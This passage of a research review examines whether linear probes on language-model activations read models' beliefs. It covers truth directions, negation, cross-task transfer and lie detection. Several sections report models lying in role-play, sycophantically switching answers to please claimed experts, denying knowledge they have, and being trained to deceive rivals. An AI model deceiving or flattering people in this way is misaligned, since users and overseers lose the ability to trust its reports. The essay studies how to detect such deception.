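3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries each consistent way of labelling the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
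4. It accepts the change if U has gone up. If U has gone down by an amount d, it still accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T falls during the search. Early on, this helps the search to escape from a bad start.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, which takes about two to four rounds per example.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) the model on these labels and tested it on new examples. The fine-tuned models did about as well as those trained on the correct labels.

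| Task | ICM | Training on existing labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

For Alpaca, the existing labels came from one human annotator per example, so they were probably noisy. On the blogging task, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so of the four tasks it is the closest to the situation these methods are meant for. The comparison with CCS is not entirely fair, because fine-tuning changes the model while CCS trains only a linear probe.

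Removing logical consistency from ICM made its results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search then almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM's performance depends mostly on predictability. They also found that models given ICM's labels performed better than models given equally accurate labels with errors in random places, perhaps because even ICM's mistakes fit what the model represents as correct. If so, the labels reflect something fairly coherent in the model, as one would expect if it had determinate beliefs.

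But ICM may find something other than what the researcher wants. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned "sun", and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM chose the sun poem no more often than chance. The preference for the sun was logically consistent but unrelated to the model's idea of a good poem. Wen and colleagues say that ICM addresses the problem of other salient features, but they didn't plant a distracting feature in their benchmarks.

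### A stress test with more realistic distractions

Canavan and colleagues ran such a test in February 2026. In place of ICM they used bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which needs less compute. The model labels examples in rounds, and each round's labels go into the prompt for the next. They compared this with CCS, PCA and a probe trained on labelled easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. The hope is that the direction this probe learns from easy statements will also work on hard ones.

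One set of experiments used maths problems from GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B was given one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, with a cue that favoured one of the two at random. When the prompt said that a professor had given one of the answers, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2. Cluster normalization did not appreciably reduce the effect of the professor cue on CCS or PCA.

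Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because it was more salient to the model. That is plausible, but they inferred the salience largely from the damage. The clusters that Farquhar and colleagues plotted are more direct evidence that salience matters, because readers can see them without knowing how a probe performed.

Other experiments used features that were already in the data. LIAR contains political statements labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy when the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, and almost every method's still did when the question was whether it was factually correct. Llama 3.1 8B may not have learned whether many of these statements are accurate, in which case there would be little factual knowledge to find.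 But this would not explain a similar result on comments from a news site, because a reader can judge both sexual explicitness and toxicity from the comment itself. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which was reliable. The first combined CCS with training on easy labelled statements, to steer the probe away from irrelevant features. The second combined the scores of many probes, for example the 128 or 256 directions along which the activations vary most (the top PCA directions), in case the direction for truth was among them but not ranked first. Some combinations weighted each probe by how often it agreed with the others, and some by how well it did on the easy statements. According to their summary, *3 Challenges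 and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), combining PCA directions avoided confusing truth with political leaning on LIAR, but not with toxicity in the news comments.

Unequal numbers of true and false answers in the training data can also worsen a probe's performance. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reported this for CCS. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA did worse when all the maths solutions were correct, but not when all were incorrect.

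Their last test is the most relevant to whether models have determinate beliefs. They mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objective answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, a method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and the political claims scores in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated

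relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for the maths solutions and X is an equal mixture of scores for both kinds of claim. The result is 100% if every political claim gets the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods came out below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the average score is the same for both kinds of claim, 60% means that the political scores vary two-thirds as much as the maths scores, as measured by variance.

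CCS failed by separating the maths from the politics, while bootstrapped prompting failed by classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe did well when Canavan and colleagues trained it to output 0.5 for the political claims, so the activations contained enough information to distinguish these claims. CCS has no such target, and its confidence loss penalizes undecided outputs even when a question has no answer. A confident output from CCS is therefore poor evidence that the model has a determinate belief.

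## Experiments that move a truth probe to new statements

Supervised probes did well in the experiments with distracting features, but Farquhar et al. and Laurito et al. tested them on texts similar to the training texts. A probe that detects truth should also work on statements of a different form. Negation is the simplest test, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value and changes little else.

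### From plain statements to negated ones

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used about 6,000 statements about six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could use more complicated patterns than a linear probe. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they did this at five layers of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b.

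Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and added a dataset about capital cities. Accuracy on unseen subjects was between 69% and 83%, excluding cities and capitals, which overlapped. They then negated some statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy on scientific facts.

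| Layer | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, with more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

For the last column, the training data included the plain versions of the scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann found that accuracy was still surprisingly poor, and concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences. But only about 3% of this training set was negated, so a probe could still fit most of it without handling negation.

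One alternative they list is "true and contains no negation". A probe for this property would classify every negated statement as false and be right about half the time. Accuracy of 37% is worse than that, so the probes must have tended to give false negated statements higher scores than true ones. A badly placed threshold between "true" and "false" can't explain this either, because if half the statements are true and the probe ranks them above the false ones, even the worst threshold gives 50%.

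Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on contrast pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score because the researcher picks whichever sign scores higher. At layer 56, the average output was 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect negation, which normalization is meant to prevent. But normalization only equalizes the averages (and here the spread) of the two groups, and these probes had a hidden layer of 100 neurons that could have picked up other differences. At layer 52, the probe found some other feature that predicted truth no better. Linear CCS probes scored only 53% to 56%.

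### A general truth direction and a polarity direction

Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better to negated statements when their training data contained the word "not". This left open whether such a probe's direction was a general truth direction or a compromise between separate directions for affirmative and negated statements. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) argue that a general direction exists, and that probes trained only on affirmative statements mix it with a second direction.

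They approximate the activations for each statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for statements of the same form about the same topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. Leaving out μ, the four possibilities are:

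| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | t_G + t_P | −t_G − t_P |
| Negated | t_G − t_P | −t_G + t_P |

Bürger and colleagues estimate both directions by minimizing the squared error of this approximation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses a simpler method, subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for affirmative and negated sentences. The sum of the two results points along t_G, and their difference points along t_P.

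Bürger and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. On affirmative statements about a topic left out of training, the AUROC was close to 1 along both t_G and t_P. On negated statements, it was still close to 1 along t_G but close to 0 along t_P. A researcher with only affirmative statements would therefore find two directions that separated true from false about equally well, and could not tell which was the general one. This is a clear case of non-unique readings, and including negated statements in the data resolves it.

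The equation also shows when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. Suppose that we build it by subtracting averages, so that it points along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus the average score of the false ones is

(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, this is positive and the probe transfers. If they are equally long, true and false statements get the same average score, and the probe does about as well as guessing. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false statements above true ones. As long as t_G and t_P are roughly at right angles, t_G ranks both kinds of statement correctly in all three cases. So a reversed ranking means that the probe has combined information about truth with something else, and even chance accuracy does not show that the model lacks a general truth direction.

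Two directions seem to be enough to represent truth in the sentences Bürger and colleagues tried. For each topic, they averaged the activations of the true and false statements separately, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth, and then applied PCA. The first two directions accounted for over 60% of the remaining variation and were almost identical to t_G and t_P. Adding sentences with "and" or "or", or sentences in German, did not produce an important third direction. Bürger and colleagues say other kinds of statement might produce one.

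Bürger and colleagues also removed t_G and t_P from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. A probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The model therefore has other features that correlate with truth only within one topic, and a probe trained on that topic may use them. They therefore recommend training on equal numbers of statements from many topics.

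Their own classifier uses t_G and a separate measure of whether the sentence is negated. It was 94% accurate on unseen topics, but an ordinary linear probe trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements reached 95%, so the mixture seems to matter more than the method. CCS reached 85%, using the same kind of contrast pair on which Levinstein and Herrmann had found it useless. The type of probe cannot explain the difference between the two CCS results, because Levinstein and Herrmann's linear CCS probes failed too. The cause may be the model, the layer or the training data, which all differed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* considers the model the most likely cause.

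The classifier also did well on lies that the model told in role-play. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent and a buyer asks about insects. The house either has no infestation, or has hidden termites and an agent who badly needs the sale. The classifier sorted 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for the ordinary linear probe. But the scenarios that led to lies also contained a reason to lie, so a classifier could have done well by detecting the difference between the prompts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, makes this a serious concern. It tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers followed the same prompt.

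### How the balance changes between layers

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on nine tasks.

| Task | Example (some reworded) |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
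| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Double counting, six cities | Of these cities, exactly 2 are German and 1 is Greek: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
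| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

A probe trained on single facts was almost perfect on new single facts from layer 4 onwards. The same probe ranked negated facts the wrong way round in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. The results on single facts alone would give no reason to prefer a middle layer to layer 4.

Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of the two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G's share was larger than t_P's, which continued to shrink. This roughly matches the equation, which gives a reversed ranking where t_P is larger and successful transfer where t_G is larger. It also fits Bürger and colleagues' finding at layer 12 of a closely related model, where true and false negated statements did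 not separate along the direction learned from affirmative statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

For simple facts, then, the inconsistency goes away when the researcher probes a later layer of the same model, as the weak-method reading predicts. But the choice of layer does not explain every failure on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last layers of LLaMA 30b, where a probe should have done well if that model worked like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their model was older and their supervised probes were not linear, and either difference could explain the failure.

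### Asking the model to judge the statement

In most of these experiments, the model's input is only a statement, with no task that requires judging whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it.

Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, measured how closely the resulting truth directions agreed. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For statements of one fact, one negated fact or two facts, the directions learned with the question were almost at right angles to those learned without it. Directions learned with differently worded requests for a judgement were close to one another. Probes trained without the question also did much worse at some layers when tested with it, especially on single facts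 and counting.

But the question made the representation of truth more uniform across tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of city statement without the question and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly without the question but averaged 0.96 with it. The question also improved transfer in the two Gemma models that Poulis and colleagues tested, but mainly from counting to simple facts.

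Some of the change in direction comes merely from adding words. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with "Green table running bright" or "Read the following sentence", the directions also moved, though less, and transfer between tasks was about the same as with no prompt. The question had little effect on the direction when they left out "Answer:". The model seems to represent truth in a form shared by facts and sums only when it is about to give a verdict. If so, probes on passively processed statements may use activations from before the model has made the judgement that researchers want to find.

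### Counting and arithmetic

Transfer was much worse when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on counting two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counting five, whereas a probe trained on counting five reached 0.82, so the activations contained some information about the right count that the first probe missed. Probes trained on one arithmetic operation did worse on two and even worse on three, and those trained on two had an AUROC below 0.65 on three.

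The model may not need to count when the list has only two cities. To check "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", it only has to check two facts, as it does for two facts joined by "and". The probe for this task became accurate in the same early and middle layers as the probes for simple facts, while the probes for longer lists and arithmetic became accurate in later layers. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list one city at a time, nearly all of the fall in AUROC came between two cities and three. This suggests that the obstacle is counting rather than the length of the list, although longer lists also make the sentences longer.

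It is hard to say what these results imply about belief, because the probe's errors have at least three possible explanations. First, the model may count badly. Poulis and colleagues labelled the statements by the correct count and did not check whether the model could judge them itself, so even a probe that read its beliefs perfectly could score badly. Second, the model may not have settled on a count by the full stop, in which case it has no determinate belief about the statement yet but might form one if it wrote out the steps. Third, the model may have the count but store it in a way that a linear probe on the last token can't read. The AUROC of 0.82 shows only that the probe picks up some information about whether the statements are correct. Performance fell on harder tasks in all four models tested, but the largest had only about 9 billion parameters.

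### Transfer between probes of answer correctness

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to mark the answers, and trained linear probes to predict the marks. The datasets were Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (questions about a passage), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) and GSM8K (harder ones).

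One study trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. Probes transferred well among the three general-knowledge datasets, but the biology and mathematics probes did not transfer well to other datasets, and performance dropped substantially for most pairs of datasets. For Qwen, the cosine similarity between probes was below 0.5 for most pairs, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

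"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these figures. Each Qwen probe has 3,584 weights, and two random directions of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a value of 0.3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Low similarity also does not prove that two probes measure different things. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 3), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.32, but they rank texts almost identically if the second activation hardly varies from text to text. The correlation of 0.59 leaves about 65% of the variation in transfer unexplained. The failed transfers are better evidence of a difference between the probes than the angles are.

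Azizian and colleagues tried several ways to make probes work better on a new dataset. A probe trained on the six other datasets together did not match one trained on the target dataset. Neither did the best weighted sum of the six other probes, even when they used the target's own labels to choose the weights. A more complex system, which sent each input to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets. In practice, this makes such probes hard to use on a new kind of question. When Azizian and colleagues tried to limit probes to accepting fewer than 30% of wrong answers, the only method that reliably stayed under that limit accepted just 24% of the right ones.

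However, these probes predict whether the model's answer is correct. A model can be wrong about a capital city because it has learned a false fact, and wrong about a sum because it made a mistake in one step. The signals that predict these errors may well differ even if the model represents the truth of statements in the same way in both subjects. And when a model gives a wrong answer that it takes to be right, the answer is still labeled "wrong", so a perfect belief detector would fail on that example. The results show that no single, easily found signal indicates correctness. They are compatible with the relative-belief reading, on which beliefs might be specific to a domain, but they do not test it directly.

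### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had more success with more varied training data. They first trained a linear probe for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on average across eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

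They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and trained a probe on all but three kinds: sentence completion, short factual questions and summarization. The same eight test datasets as before came from those three kinds, and accuracy on them rose to about 70%. The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance. This fits the idea that each dataset has its own accidental signs of truth. A probe trained on one dataset can rely on those signs, but they conflict across many datasets, so only the features the datasets share remain useful.

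One of those shared features may be GPT-4's writing style. Many of the datasets contained only correct answers, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write convincing false ones. A probe could have gained some of its accuracy on both the old and new tasks by recognizing that style rather than truth.

It is unclear why training on varied datasets helped here when training on six datasets did so little for Azizian and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used many more datasets, and mostly gave the model finished answers to read instead of grading answers it had generated, which brings their target closer to statement truth. Their probe also used more information from the model. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that carry information between tokens, it combined the outputs of those that had best predicted truth on the training tasks. So even if the probe found a universal signal,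 that signal was spread over several layers and, at 70% accuracy, was still weak.

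## Experiments that look for more than one truth direction

The transfer experiments mostly compared probes trained on different data. But even within a single dataset, many directions may separate the true statements from the false ones. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, looked for such directions besides the one that CCS finds.

### Twenty probes at right angles

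Roger used two models: UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, trained only to predict text. For each model he kept the datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. He then trained a series of CCS probes, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Roger stopped at 20 probes. When he trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20, especially on UnifiedQA, where it went from 92% for the original probe to 91% for the next. Burns and colleagues had hoped that a model would have only a few truth-like features, in which case a few extra bits of information would be enough to pick out its beliefs. Roger replies that blends of his 20 probes often work well too. If each probe is either in or out of the blend, there are 2²⁰ blends (about a million), and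 choosing one takes 20 bits.

Two results make these probes less impressive. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets (with the sign chosen using labels, as for CCS), so truth must be easy to find in those data. Also, the CCS loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text.

In a comment on the post, one of the developers of CCS accepted the result but doubted that the 20 probes represented different features. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many boundaries will fit between them. Suppose each text has two activations, both +1 if the text is true and both −1 if it is false. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their scores match on every text. Removing the direction (1, 0) sets the first activation to zero, and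 the second probe still works perfectly. Removing the direction (1, 1), which joins the two clusters, moves every text to (0, 0), so no probe can tell true texts from false ones.

Roger saw the same pattern in his models. Removing the CCS direction made little difference, but removing the direction between the average true text and the average false text brought both CCS and supervised probes down to chance accuracy. The CCS developer took this as a sign that the model has, in effect, a single truth feature. Other commenters pointed out that the result follows largely from linear algebra, because removing that direction gives true and false texts the same average along every remaining direction, which usually leaves a linear probe with little to separate them by. One commenter generated artificial data with two independent features that each predicted the label, and linear probes failed there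 too after the single direction was removed. Roger's results are therefore consistent with a model that stores one truth feature many times over or one that has several different truth features.

If the probes give the same answers on all cases, including new ones, a researcher can use any of them. If they disagree on some cases, the readings are not unique, and the belief a researcher attributes to the model depends on the choice of probe. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether probes agree. Two probes that get 92% and 91% of the same yes-or-no questions right might disagree on as few as 1% of them or as many as 17%, depending on how many mistakes they share.

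### Perfect probes that disagree on new cases

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an example where non-uniqueness matters. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, so the required answer for allies is always the true bit. A probe trained only on prompts from allies therefore gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the true bit or the required answer, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing".

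In one experiment, Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and trained two probes on ally trials, one with a reference prompt and the other with a differently worded prompt. Both probes were 100% accurate on new ally trials with the second wording. On rival trials with that wording, the reference probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other had 0.080, a difference that no number of ally trials could have revealed.

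Training probes on both kinds of trial separates the two targets. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained only on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while those trained on both allies and rivals averaged 1.000. The second group also had about twice as many training examples, so the labels may not account for all of the gain. The prompt also states the bit, so the probes may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief about the world.

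Wording can create the same ambiguity. In one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models produced themselves, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it did know. Nearly all of these lies are denials, so checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, built several lie-detecting directions by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and subtracting the average activations. Adding characters who falsely deny knowledge improved the ranking of these lies. But when they compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies with identical wording, every such direction at the model's middle layer scored within the range of random directions, so the improvement had come from recognizing the words of a denial.

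### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of disagreement across a wide range of statements. They argue that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and began with five types of truth.

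| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. (reworded) |

They added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, with an introduction from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, they counted this as a lie. The honest cases had the same questions and introductions, but the user preferred the answer the model had already given.

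The expectation-inverted dataset consists of ordinary true and false statements that follow a request to pretend to be dishonest. Since the user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. But a single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each of them as the best individual probe.

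Jayabahu's game helps explain the score of 0.28. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the false statements are the ones the user asked for. A probe that had learned only to detect falsehood would score near 0 on ordinary facts, so this probe had probably learned a mixture of falsehood and what the user asked for. The joint probe can't be detecting literal truth either, because it has to rank true statements above false ones in the ordinary datasets and below them after the request to be dishonest. It detects something closer to honesty, or to doing what the context calls for, than to literal truth.

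The failure on sycophantic lies may come partly from the format, since the model's reply there names a lettered option, whereas most of the truth datasets contain full statements. The model may also treat the expert's answer as true for the length of the conversation, as the relative-belief reading would allow. Further training seems to matter too. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have only learned to predict text. Probes trained on the types of truth other than ethical had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Qwen models showed the same change only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this reorganization of the models' representations may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though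 the comparison doesn't show whether the reorganization causes the sycophancy or the reverse.

### Comparing probes by their scores

Azizian and colleagues treated small cosine similarities between probes as evidence that tasks have different truth directions. Most of the similarities in Ying and colleagues' data were also near zero, even between probes that worked almost perfectly on each other's datasets. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

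Ordinary cosine similarity gives full weight even to activations that hardly vary between texts. In this model, almost all the variation lies along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Ying and colleagues therefore use Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by how much the activations vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weight vectors of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each activation varies and how much each pair of activations varies together. Take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is

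(1 × 1 − 3 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = −8/10 = −0.8

so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Now suppose that the two activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 0.1. The weighted similarity is

(100 × 1 − 0.1 × 9) / (100 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) = 99.1/100.9 ≈ 0.98

The probes disagree only about an activation that barely changes, so they rank the texts almost identically.

For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each, measured how similar the two probes were, and tested how well the first worked on the second dataset. A linear fit using the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, R² was at least 0.957 for the weighted similarity and at most 0.553 for the ordinary one.

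The R² of 0.98 is less remarkable than it sounds, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. One probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly always right there. The other must also do well if its scores closely follow the first probe's, and should do about as well as guessing if they are unrelated. Training the comparison probe also requires labels from the test domain, so researchers can't use the measure to find out whether a probe will work where no labels exist.

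Weighted similarity is still useful for telling redundant probes from rival ones, but the result depends on the texts. If the variances in the example were 0.1 and 100 instead, the weighted similarity of the same two probes would be close to −1, so they would be opposed on those texts even though they are interchangeable on the original ones.

### Removing a direction and searching again

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues adapted a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and trains another probe on what remains. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the list of activations for a text, the removal step is

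h′ = h − (h·v)v

All texts now have the same value along v, namely zero, so the next probe has to use something else.

Ying and colleagues first trained probes on all the domains at once and found five directions, at right angles to one another, that each worked well in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a scenario in which a model lies about insider trading. After removing these five, they found and removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. The main text lists 14 general and shared directions, while an appendix lists 22. Finally, they trained probes on each domain separately. Most of the resulting directions were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

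The five general directions may be five copies of the same information, like the two activations in the example about Roger's probes. Removing a probe's direction doesn't remove everything the probe could have used, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ideal for erasing a concept. The domain-specific directions are different, because they match the general ones only inside a domain. A researcher with labels from only one domain could mistake one of them for a general truth direction. Bürger and colleagues recommend training on many topics because of this risk.

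A stricter method, LEACE, removes all the information that a linear probe could use to separate true from false in a chosen domain. After Ying and colleagues applied it to one domain, probes trained on other domains were as accurate as before in their own domains, but many no longer transferred to certain others. If all the domains had relied on exactly the same direction, erasing it for one would have erased it for all. They conclude that domains share directions in overlapping groups, mostly of three to six domains. That estimate depends on a simplified model in which a probe's performance is the sum of contributions from separate subspaces.

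### Whether the general direction is only a blend

A direction may separate true from false statements in every domain even if the model has no general representation of truth. For example, one activation might be +1 for true statements about history, −1 for false ones, and 0 for statements about chemistry, while another does the same for chemistry and is 0 for history. A probe trained only on history would have weights (1, 0) and could only guess about chemistry. A probe trained on both subjects could learn weights (1, 1) and classify both perfectly, although the model represents truth separately for each. Success after joint training is therefore weak evidence of a general truth feature.

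Transfer without joint training is better evidence. The history probe in the example is useless for chemistry, but each of Ying and colleagues' probes for the five types of truth worked on the other four, so those five must have something in common in the model's activations. The case for a blend is stronger when the domains include sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, because probes transferred poorly to and from those, and only joint training produced a probe that covered them.

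Ying and colleagues also tested whether Llama-8B uses the directions. They took about 1,000 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then shifted the model's activations along a direction and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. They were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on the questions where the model already favoured the correct answer most strongly.

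One explanation Ying and colleagues offer is that the general direction is a blend, and only its domain-specific components influence what the model writes. The results fit this explanation, since the direction for sycophantic lying did even more harm than the general direction, and a blend would include some of the sycophantic-lying direction. But the test questions were all factual, which favours directions trained on facts. A general direction trained only on the five types of truth might have done better.

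Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found much larger effects by searching directly for directions that change a model's answers. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They then looked for up to five directions at right angles to one another. Adding any one of these to the activations for a false statement should turn "No" into "Yes", and removing it from the activations for a true statement should turn "Yes" into "No". The directions also had to leave responses to unrelated instructions mostly unchanged. To test the directions, they removed random blends of them and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

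| Model | One direction | Blends of three | Blends of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3B | 98.6% | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 9B | 100% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 100% | 53.7% | 27.1% |

The larger models have several directions that can change a verdict. Yu and colleagues suggest that these may correspond to different components of factual reasoning, such as certainty or particular subjects, but they have not identified what any of the directions represents. "Yes" always meant "true" in their prompts, so the directions might control agreement instead of truth. A prompt in which "No" meant "true" would help distinguish the two.

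They also report that only one direction in each set overlaps with the direction found by subtracting averages. The others have similarities to it of around 0.000000001. Even random directions are rarely this close to perpendicular, so the search procedure almost certainly forced the similarities to zero. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

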